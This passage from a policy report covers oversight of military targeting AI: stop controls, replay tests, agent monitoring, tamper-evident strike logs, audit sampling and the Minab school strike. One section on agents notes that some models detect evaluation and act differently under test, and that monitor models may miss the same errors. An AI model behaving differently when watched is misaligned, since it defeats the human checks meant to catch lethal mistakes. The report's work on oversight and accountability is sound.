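1. *Fix the thresholds in advance.* Each one needs a number and an action. A commander who chooses the number in the middle of an operation will be tempted to set it just above the current error rate.
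2. *Alert someone who can act.* The alert should go to the shift leader and to an officer outside the unit, whose own record does not depend on how many targets the cell clears. Operators also need a way to report odd behaviour that no measure covers. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, treat such a channel, together with a fallback or "kill switch", as something a military system needs before it counts as ready.
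3. *Slow down or narrow the use.* The unit can add a second reviewer, reduce the number of recommendations it accepts, or switch off the function that is failing, such as recognition of one type of vehicle at night.
4. *Fall back to manual control.* For a weapon, this means that an operator takes over the functions that the software was performing. For a targeting tool, analysts go back to searching and checking by hand.
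5. *Suspend the system.* In Britain, staff must take a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Anyone on shift should be able to order a suspension. The unit then preserves the logs and the model version, and sends back for review every target that the faulty version recommended and nobody has yet struck.
6. *Return it to service on written conditions.* Engineers have found the cause, the repaired version passes both the cases that failed and the original tests, and a named officer outside the unit has signed. For the first weeks, the unit confirms more outcomes than usual.

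Manual fallback is the step forces are most likely to overestimate. About 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person cell. If Maven failed, they would produce about 1% of that output by hand, so the commander has to decide beforehand which targets still matter at that rate. The staff must also remember how to do the work by hand. The UK Ministry of Defence calls it essential that training include situations that force crews back to older methods. A unit that never practises those methods will probably find reasons to keep a tool running when its reliability is in doubt.

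The AutoPractices Project suggests that a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts decide on the system's return to use. The panel would choose whether to keep using it, pause it, update it or retire it. This is sensible for a serious failure, but it would be too slow for every false alarm. If each alert led to a week without the tool, operators would stop reporting faults.

### Why a stop button may not stop anything

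A stop control works only if somebody notices the problem, understands it and sends the command, and the system receives that command in time. If those steps take 15 seconds and a munition needs eight seconds from the start of its dive to impact, the control is useless once the dive begins. The Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown was in a similar position. With software that issues 1,000 recommendations an hour, a ten-minute delay before suspension lets through about 170 more, although staff can still recall any that nobody has acted on.

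If the link is cut, even an alert operator can do nothing. Armies already have procedures for drones that lose their signal. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest building on these procedures for AI, with limits on where a system may operate and how long it may act before a human has to check in. These limits have to be stored on the weapon itself.

The weapon's default response to jamming matters most. A weapon that runs until it receives a stop command will continue its attack, whereas one that needs a fresh signal every few minutes will stop when its current permission expires. The second arrangement is much safer for anyone near the target, but it also gives the enemy an easy defence, and commanders will press for longer permissions. A munition can travel a long way in a few minutes, so a time limit needs an area limit as well. An area limit depends on accurate position data, which an enemy can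 corrupt with false satellite-navigation signals.

Shutting a system down when it malfunctions can also be unsafe. The UK Ministry of Defence tells developers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means it keeps working in some form. A surveillance drone can fly home if something goes wrong, but a ship's missile defence that shuts down at the first anomaly leaves the crew exposed, so it needs a simpler mode that the crew can still operate.

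### An invented test with 40 wrong recommendations

Replaying past recommendations can show whether reviewers catch mistakes, which the measures above do not. In this invented example, a training officer takes 400 past recommendations and runs them again on a separate system with no connection to weapons or live target lists. Investigators have since established that 360 were right and 40 wrong. The reviewers see all 400 in random order and reject 22 of the 40 wrong ones.

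That is a catch rate of 55%, but with only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 70% (95% interval).

The commander may conclude that review misses many errors. On cases like these, the team probably approves between 30% and 60% of the wrong recommendations it sees, and the result rules out a catch rate of 90%. If the unit had required 80% in advance, the team has clearly failed, since even the top of the interval is only about 70%. A score of 30 out of 40 would have been harder to judge, because its interval, about 60% to 86%, includes the required 80%. The right response would then have been a longer test.

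The commander cannot conclude that the team is better than a coin toss, because the interval includes 50%. The result also doesn't show how many wrong strikes the unit approves, since that depends on how often the tool is wrong as well. With 20 wrong recommendations a day, as in the earlier example, a 55% catch rate would let nine through, and the interval would give a range of six to twelve.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether a cell is catching wrong recommendations. Suppose that two cells each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each approves 95%. The first cell has rejected all 50 wrong ones. The second has rejected 50 at random, so about 48 of the targets it approved are wrong. In the replay, the first cell would reject all 40 wrong cases and the second about two.

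The test also has to count correct recommendations that reviewers reject, since a team could catch every error by rejecting everything. If this team also rejected 18 of the 360 correct cases, the commander would know that it turns down about 5% of correct recommendations. Narrowing the interval around 55% to ten points either way takes about 95 wrong cases, and narrowing it to five points takes about 380. A unit can reach those numbers by running a new set of 40 wrong cases each month, provided the cases are independent.

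Wrong recommendations must never go into a live queue to test people. If a reviewer approved one, only another piece of software or another tired officer could prevent a real strike. The replay avoids this danger but is somewhat less realistic. Reviewers who know that nobody can die may be careless, and those who know that they are being scored may be unusually careful. The 40 cases also include only mistakes that someone eventually discovered, and the undiscovered ones may be the hardest to catch.

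### When an agent takes many steps between approvals

A monitor can compare each recommendation from a targeting tool with one human decision. An AI agent may search files, choose sources, discard some, run calculations and draft an order before a person sees anything. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task has about a 61% chance of containing no error. Some mistakes will be harmless, and the agent may correct others, but the officer who reads the finished order cannot tell which of the 50 steps to doubt.

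Monitoring therefore has to track the agent's steps rather than its result. The platform can record every tool the agent uses, alert a person when it tries to use one outside its allowed list, and pause it after a set number of steps or minutes. For the hypothetical strike-planning agent, it would be useful to alert a person if the target changes after the commander has approved the plan, or if a plan rests on a single report.

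*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes scoring human control over military AI agents by the weakest of six measures, including a budget for irreversible actions and the time since the last check-in. It would restrict the agents in stages as the score falls. The paper illustrates this only with an invented drone mission.

Rao and colleagues report several other proposals and their difficulties. Giving each agent its own identifier would help staff trace actions to the agent that took them, though this is not yet standardised. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning has shown early promise, but researchers still don't know the best way to do it. Keeping that reasoning readable may also require a slower or slightly weaker agent. A human who monitors the agent live may be unable to keep up. A second model can read faster, but it may miss the same mistakes as the agent if both come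 from the same developer.

Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. This makes the replay method less reliable for agents. Checks on agents should look like ordinary work, and the monitoring software should run where the agents have no permission to change it. When several agents work across a network, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all of them at one instant, so investigators may be unable to tell which agent acted first.

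### When nobody knows whether the strike was right

Accuracy is the most important measure of a targeting model, but in war it is often the hardest to obtain. Rao and colleagues quote research on AI in general, which found that confirmed answers for deployed systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". After a strike, drone footage can show that a building collapsed, but not who was inside or whether the tool had identified the man analysts wanted, and troops may never reach the site to find out.

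Suppose a force strikes 100 recommended targets and establishes the truth about 30, three of which were wrong. The error rate among those 30 is 10%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 3%, if the other 70 were all right, to 73%, if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the 30 are not a fair sample. A tank in open desert is much easier to confirm than a person in an apartment, and it is also less likely to have been struck by mistake.

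The sample is also lopsided because combat assessment is done only after strikes. Nobody learns whether the targets that reviewers rejected were real, or how many real targets the software never flagged. If analysts use the same model to assess the damage, the assessment may confirm the model's original mistake, for example by labelling a wrecked bus as a wrecked launcher.

The best partial remedy is random checks. Each week, a separate team could check a sample of recommendations, including some that reviewers rejected, against other sensors or sources before anyone acts on them. The team would also check some objects that the tool did not flag. It would thoroughly investigate a few past strikes, chosen at random, whether or not anyone has complained. This work takes surveillance hours that commanders want for finding new targets, and some cases will stay unresolved. The team should report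 those as unknown, because counting them as correct would inflate the tool's measured accuracy, especially where the force has little information.

### Disconnected units and sensitive records

A unit without a connection cannot send its measurements to headquarters or receive an order to suspend a faulty model, so it may keep using a version for days after everyone else has stopped. An expiry date on each version would limit that, but could leave the unit without the tool when it most needs it. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to monitor a system in an isolated, secure setting, and Rao and colleagues list no settled method.

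The AutoPractices Project recommends recorders like the "black boxes" in airliners, and suggests that they could send data over a network to remote storage instead of being physical devices. A unit without a connection would need a physical recorder. A munition destroys its own recorder on impact, so the launcher has to keep a copy of the munition's settings and of everything it transmitted before losing contact.

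Monitoring data is also dangerous to hold. Engineers need error rates by terrain, weather and camouflage to improve a model, but an enemy could use the same figures to fool it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that combining data to build a model can raise the model's security classification, and the same reasoning applies to records of its failures. Sending the data by radio may give away a unit's position. Records of how fast each officer works and when they tire are personal as well as secret. If commanders use them for discipline, staff will learn to leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it.

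A force can reduce these risks by keeping the records of individual reviewers separate from the error tables, storing details locally and sending only summaries. But investigators cannot tell from a summary why a particular strike went wrong, so somebody has to preserve the full record until they have had a chance to ask for it.

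## Auditing decisions and investigating failures

Auditors and investigators usually start work weeks or months after a strike, by which time staff may have changed posts and engineers may have replaced the model. They can reconstruct the decision only if the system saved the relevant records at the time.

### What the record of a strike must hold

An article in The Cove proposes keeping a record for every strike recommended by AI, listing the model, its confidence, the checks staff made and any doubts about the training data, though an outsider would need more information to audit the decision.

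| Part of the record | What to save | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Copies of the images, reports and database entries, each with its date and source | Somebody may correct the originals after the strike |
| Model | Version, settings and an archived copy | To run the same case again |
| Recommendation | Target, rank, confidence and proposed weapon, as issued | Some models give a different answer the second time |
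| Approver's screen | What appeared, in what order, and which warnings the approver opened or dismissed | A warning deep in a database may never have reached the approver |
| Approval | Name, post, authority, written reason, and the times of opening and deciding | To find rushed reviews and officers who exceeded their authority |
| Outcome | Weapon, time and place of impact, damage assessment, later reports of civilian harm | To connect a complaint with a decision |

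The inputs to a decision are the easiest part of the record to get wrong. Suppose the record holds only a link to a database entry that classifies a building as a barracks. After the strike, an analyst corrects the entry to "school", and the link now opens the corrected version. An investigator who follows it may conclude that the approver ignored the word "school", which was not on the screen when they approved the strike.

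Rejected recommendations need a record too. Without one, an auditor cannot tell whether reviewers were turning down bad targets or approving everything they saw.

### Protecting the record, and who may read it

The usual protection against tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. Each log entry stores a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

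hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 200, its hash no longer matches the one included in entry 201. They would have to recompute every later entry to hide the change. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that in seconds, so the unit should send its latest hash to an office outside its command at short intervals. A rewritten chain would then not match the outside copy. The hash reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, so a court or parliamentary office could hold it without seeing any secrets.

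A chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, but not that the entry was true. It also cannot reveal unlogged strikes, though auditors can look for those by comparing the approvals with records kept for other reasons, such as the count of munitions fired.

Secrecy is a harder problem than tampering. A complete strike record contains intelligence sources, the model's weaknesses and officers' names, so only people with the right clearances can read it. Everyone else may get a redacted version or nothing. Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's report of nearly 400 pages on an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers on 1 March 2026. The Army heavily redacted the report and blanked out more than 50 pages completely. It gave the soldiers' families a copy but has not made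 the report public, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The dead were Americans whose relatives could press for answers. Foreign victims of a strike will probably find it harder to get even a redacted report.

A military force can write a public version of an investigation report alongside the secret one, setting out the order of events and which checks failed. Someone with security clearance outside the chain of command should then confirm that each deletion protects secret information rather than someone's reputation.

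### Who can audit

The people with the best access to a system tend to be the least independent of it.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | None, since it reviews its own work | Its own logs and everyone on the shift | Can change its habits at once, but not the software |
| The programme's own staff | Low, because they want the system to succeed | The model, its tests and its developers | Can have faults fixed |
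| Inspector general | Fair: inside the department, outside the commands | Most classified records | Recommends, and checks what follows |
| GAO | High: works for Congress | Broad, but operational secrets are difficult | Recommends only |
| Legislature | High, though party loyalty matters | Hearings, closed briefings and legal demands | Can change the law or withhold money |
| Outside experts | High | Public material, witnesses and leaks | Publicity |

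The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) has examined how the CDAO governs and buys AI. Its report DODIG-2025-039 lists one recommendation as "closed", which means the office has verified the correction, and another as "resolved", which means only that managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable step. The Inspector General Act limits the office's independence by letting the defense secretary stop an inquiry that touches operational plans or intelligence if he judges this necessary for national security, although Congress must be told.

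GAO's recommendations sometimes work. After one, the CDAO set up a yearly check on whether its AI strategy needs revision, and GAO accepted this as meeting the recommendation. GAO's advice on defining the AI workforce has been less successful.

Any auditor on the list may also need access to the supplier's models and data. When GAO published a framework for auditing AI in 2021, its chief data scientist, Taka Ariga, stressed the right to inspect both. He warned in FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies* that it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could use intellectual property to avoid scrutiny. Auditors have little leverage to negotiate access after an accident, so the right to inspect belongs in the purchase contract. FedScoop also reports that an earlier attempt to audit the Pentagon's AI ran into trouble because there was no standard definition of AI and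 no inventory of systems to examine.

### GAO's review of October 2026

A review that GAO published on 14 October 2026 appears to be the fullest public audit of the Pentagon's own safeguards. GAO surveyed ten components, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

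Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Responsible AI tenets. KJZZ reports that officials for four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials for six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Officials for three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in service.

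The central effort was also behind. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were unfinished. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the seven empty posts in the CDAO's ten-post Responsible AI Division while the office was restructuring. According to GAO, the division's duties included both assessing and monitoring AI and streamlining the policies that slow its adoption. That is a lot of work for three people, and the two duties may conflict.

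The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to settle shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Military Times reports that during the gap, four components ran into difficulties that closer collaboration might have eased. When the council resumed, it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

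GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed with both. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to read much into that. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, one would specify which organisations handle which parts of AI collaboration, and the other would assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying the AI workforce.

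Four of the ten projects GAO surveyed had requirements out of line with the department's own tenets. That is good evidence that the problem exists, but it gives little indication of how common it is. GAO selected the projects, so they may not be typical of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon counted. Even if the projects had been drawn at random, the result would be consistent with anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all projects having the problem.

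Some of the answers are also ambiguous. The six teams that identified risks may have been more careful than the four that did not, since a team that doesn't look for risks won't find any. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may work on a project that has a good plan for it. The survey also recorded only what officials reported about their projects and did not test whether the tools work. The findings about unfilled posts and missed meetings are firmer because they don't depend on the sample.

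### How many approvals to check

Auditors of a busy targeting cell cannot read every file, so they have to sample. Suppose a unit has approved 1,000 strikes, and 20 of the files contain no evidence independent of the tool. If an auditor draws *n* files at random, the chance of missing all 20 is

C(980, *n*) / C(1000, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* files from *a*.

| Files checked | Chance of missing all 20 | Bad files found on average | Hours of work at two hours a file |
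|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 29% | 1.2 | 120 |
| 150 | 4% | 3 | 300 |
| 205 | 1% | 4.1 | 410 |

An auditor who checks 60 of 1,000 files and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 48 of the 1,000 are bad. Headquarters could easily read the clean report as proof that all of them were sound.

Auditors can find more bad files by using what they already know about the approvals, such as how long each one took. Suppose that 100 of the approvals took less than 30 seconds, and 15 of the 20 bad files are among them. An auditor who reads all 100 and a random 50 of the remaining 900 reads as many files as in the second row, and is certain to see those 15. The auditor needs to report the two groups separately, because combining them would make the unit look worse than it is. The auditor must also draw the sample from the complete log, because these calculations don't hold if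 the unit chooses the files.

In an audit, the definition of a bad file matters as much as the number of files checked. Auditors who check only that evidence is present would pass a file with a database entry, a satellite image and a signature, even if the image is ten years old.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 182, most of them children. Within two weeks, a military inquiry had preliminarily found that US forces carried out the attack, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In July, Associated Press (2026) wrote that the Trump administration had not yet directly accepted blame or released the findings.

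The Pentagon still had not published the inquiry's report in October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story, reports that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. It does not appear to have published the report since, so what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials.

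In most of their accounts, the main cause of the Minab school strike is old data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The article adds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

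The officials disagree about how much the software mattered. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people. CNN's sources said the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence, but staff ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

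These accounts call for different fixes. If staff saw the alerts and dismissed them, adding more would do little good, and the Pentagon should look at the pressure staff were under. If they were waiting for a warning from Maven that never came, they had misunderstood what it checked. Both could be true, since the alerts may have come from one tool while the staff trusted another. A log of who saw which warning would show what happened, but nobody has released one.

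Claude's role is just as unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude suggested this target.

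To establish AI's part, an inquiry would need to find out:

- *How the site became a target.* The first entry in the target file would show whether a person nominated it, software did, or it came from a list drawn up before the war.
- *What the software did with it.* Maven may have ranked the site, paired it with a weapon, or only displayed it.
- *What the approver saw.* A saved screen would show whether the age of the intelligence was visible, and whether any warning was.
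- *How long each check took.* US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising them. Timestamps would show what that meant for this file.
- *Whether a different tool would have caught it.* Palantir has since built tools that re-review intelligence for inconsistencies. Investigators could run the original file through them, along with a few hundred sound ones to count the false alarms.

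The last test could help AI's reputation as easily as hurt it. If software that compares old and new satellite images immediately flags the school's walls and playground, Minab may show that the force used too little automatic checking.

Some of the delay has a reasonable explanation. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers, Egypt Independent reports. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete. It would find it harder to postpone an interim report due on a fixed date.

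### Reporting near misses

Civil aviation investigates accidents, but it also collects reports of mistakes that did not lead to one. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend a pilot's licence. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and notices in time can send NASA a report, and NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate body investigates accidents to find the cause without assigning blame.

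Three features of this system would suit military AI. The office that collects the reports cannot punish anyone, people who admit an honest mistake face little penalty, and the lessons reach crews who were not involved. In a targeting near miss, a reviewer might discover that a recommended "command post" is a clinic, or an operator might abort a strike because the munition has locked on to the wrong truck. Nobody dies in such cases, and under most routines they would go unrecorded. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so engineers could find a pattern in them sooner.

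The analyst's 2019 observation about Minab was in effect a near-miss report, but it went to the wrong place. A reporting system therefore needs an officer who must act on each report, correct the target database if necessary, and tell the sender what happened. Commanders should not treat a rise in reports as a failure, because it may mean only that staff have started to trust the system. A unit that reports nothing for six months is probably a bigger worry.

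The aviation model only partly fits military AI. Pilots have a personal stake in safe flying because they are on board, but the people at risk from a targeting mistake are far away and often on the enemy's side. Secrecy also stops a unit from circulating the details of a mistake, though the unit could still share the pattern without revealing the place or the target. For instance, it could report that a detector confuses water tankers with fuel trucks at dusk.

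Pentagon officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons learned from buying AI, because department policy did not require it. A Senate bill would create a central repository for AI incidents.

Some military inquiries already separate causes from blame, but they lack the rest of the model. According to Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, the investigation of the Kuwait attack set out to establish facts, and an official said that looking for wrongdoing would have needed a different approach. The investigation recommended no discipline, and the readable parts offer little analysis of what the Army should improve. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, asked Congress for an outside inquiry because the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

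### Who answers when everyone followed the procedure

Suppose an operator completes a checklist, a commander approves a target that staff have validated, and a supplier delivers software that meets its contract. The strike still kills children because a database entry was years out of date. The operator, commander and supplier can each blame someone else, but the operator is the easiest to blame because they were the last to use the system.

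NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine leaves responsibility with the commander, including for compliance with the law of war. This rule is sound for the decision to strike and the pace of work, but less satisfactory for a defect the commander could not have detected.

Criminal law leaves a larger gap. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which The Cove's article uses as its legal basis, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or had enough information to recognise it, and did not do what they could to stop it. A model is not a subordinate in this sense, so the rule applies more naturally to a commander who lets staff skip the checks than to one who trusts a bad recommendation. An honest, reasonable mistake is also generally not a war crime.

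Minab has already prompted a dispute over what counts as reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding and uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal court.

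Suppliers have considerable protection in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The third condition is useful for AI because a developer who keeps quiet about a known weakness risks losing the protection. Under international law, however, the state is responsible for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty.

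A force can reduce gaps in accountability by deciding before an operation who will answer for what. The commander would answer for the decision, the pace and the number of reviewers. An operator would answer only for checks that they had the time and information to make. The programme office would answer for known faults and connections between systems, and the supplier for defects it hid and changes it did not disclose. Somebody also has to be responsible for keeping every entry in the target database up to date, a duty that nobody seems to have effectively held before Minab. Staff can test the list on a past accident by asking each person which part they would have been responsible for, then assign whatever is left over.

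## Keeping adoption fast without dropping the safeguards

Every safeguard described so far takes time, and the Pentagon's leaders have decided that they cannot afford to lose much of it.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth made the official case for speed in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race and orders every part of the department to become "AI-first". His central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

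Seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader, are supposed to show everyone else how fast to work. They include GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps that lead to a strike). The CDAO runs Agent Network with several regional commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Both projects had the same six months to produce a first demonstration, even though GenAI.mil is used for work such as writing memos and a mistake in Agent Network can kill people.

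| Deadline | What the strategy requires |
|---|---|
| 7 days after refusing a CDAO request for data | A justification to the under secretary for research and engineering |
| 8 February 2026 | Data catalogues, AI integration leads, and three more projects to speed up in each component |
| 9 April 2026 | Benchmarks for the objectivity of models |
| 8 July 2026 | "Any lawful use" in contracts for AI services |
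| 9 July 2026 | First demonstrations of the seven projects |
| 30 days after a model's public release | The new model in the hands of the forces |

Hegseth's memo sets no deadline for testing standards or monitoring after fielding, and it lists testing, certification and security approvals as "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The memo sets no expiry date for these waivers and does not require the board to publish them. On paper, this power covers most American safeguards, because the Responsible AI tenets, the software pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all departmental policy. The directive has its own waiver procedure, though, which reserves the decision for the deputy secretary.

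The strategy also ties future funding mainly to how much people use a tool and to its "mission impact". Mission impact could include accuracy if the CDAO chooses to measure it. If the CDAO mostly counts use, a team that adds a careful review step may lose funding to one that doesn't.

Hegseth's November memo on counter-drone weapons creates a similar incentive. Vincent reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction". This is reasonable, since a base without defences remains in danger. But Vincent mentions no requirement to record the risk of approving a faulty system. If officials have to account only for delays and denials, they will try harder to avoid those than to avoid approving faulty systems.

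Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth telling an audience at SpaceX in Texas that "responsible AI" now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully. Truthfulness overlaps with the "reliable" of the 2020 principles, but the new definition has no counterpart to "traceable" or "governable", and Hegseth rejected "equitable AI". The 2020 "equitable" principle also covered unintended bias, which affects accuracy. A detector that works badly on one region's vehicles will pick more wrong targets there. The strategy doesn't repeal the 2020 principles, but it orders the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo, so their future depends largely on how broadly the CDAO reads that order.

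### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare and Project Agincourt, which has a year to prepare the command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

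The project is trying out "warfighting acquisition", in which troops, engineers and companies develop systems together and commanders near the front have more say over funding. Regional commanders would choose their own mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe need different ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects most of the funding and contracting to stay with the military services.

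Much of the project's authority comes from an office that Hegseth created in June through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The office covers smaller drones, defences against drones, and software for autonomy and swarms, but not the largest existing programmes. It decides whether a programme may move to its next stage, writes the safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and judges when a system is ready for mass production. It can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

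One office with all these powers can fix a fault without waiting for five others, and it cannot easily blame them for a failure. But the people who judge the test results also have production milestones to meet. The Pentagon's central test office has lost about half its people, while this office is exempt from staff cuts. It can also classify information about its own systems, and other officials must coordinate with it before they discuss these programmes with Congress, so it has considerable influence over who hears about a bad test. Some outside checks remain. The Pentagon's general counsel supervises the office's lawyers, and the June memo does not exempt autonomous weapons from the senior review.

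In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser promise demanding tests, writing that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes another line: "Urgency does not excuse imprecision." If they mean it, the testing could be stricter than a review based mostly on documents. But the letter gives no start date for operational testing, and neither account of it mentions an error rate that would get a system cancelled. The Army is already working to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028.

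A one-page memo of 30 November sets the timetable for the command itself. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and tell the services what career fields to create for robotics. Talks with Congress about the command's purchasing powers were due by 31 December, and the choice of commander was to reach President Trump by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to start work by 1 October 2027.

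Reports differ on how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. Greenberg Traurig writes that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, although the commander needs Senate confirmation and the command's own budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. West and Strasiser write that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

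### How much delay reviews cause

The strategy treats reviews as a cause of delay but gives no measured time for any of them. Most other published figures cover the whole period from request to delivery, so they don't show how long the reviews alone take.

The Army's purchase of counter-drone interceptors shows how quickly it can buy and receive new equipment. Ingraham, in *From the Army Acquisition Executive*, writes that within ten days of the start of Operation Epic Fury, the Army had contracts for 13,000 interceptors of a kind it had never bought before, and equipment was arriving by day 20. He credits streamlined authority and decisions that no longer travel up and down a long chain. But Ingraham runs the system he is praising, and he doesn't say how long testing took or how well the interceptors worked.

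The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon Built a Faster Engine, Nobody Built the Steering*, by a former head of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, describes the harm caused by slow adoption. Soldiers fire $400,000 Stinger missiles at drones worth a few hundred dollars because cheap interceptors proven in Ukraine have no quick route into American units. An enemy can defeat a jammer with a software update in hours, while the American response takes months. This is probably the best argument for speed, and it applies to updates at least as much as to first approvals. The author also complains that the Pentagon's reforms sped up development and deployment, but nobody measures whether fielded systems still work once the enemy adapts. He thinks the Pentagon made the same mistake when it spent $75 billion on countering roadside bombs.

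In a 2025 survey for MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI*, 44% of Pentagon technology managers blamed stalled AI projects on insufficient cybersecurity planning, 43% on governance and compliance, and 39% on a lack of funding. Only 27% of the organisations had an approved framework for governing AI. Some projects may therefore be stuck because nobody has written the rules, and a board that waives rules cannot fix that. These are opinions, and the survey did not measure how long delays lasted.

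The timing of a review may matter as much as its length. A tester who first sees a screen a week before fielding can only approve it or hold everything up, but in the first month could have had it redesigned in an afternoon. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with those of companies that develop complex products quickly. The companies bring in testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. GAO found little of this in the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending, and argued that adopting these practices would speed up purchases. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

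### Whether safeguards make people adopt AI faster

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI argued, contrary to Hegseth, that safeguards speed up adoption by building the trust needed to overcome hesitation, according to GAO's summary. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology goes further, saying Responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI", Military Times reports.

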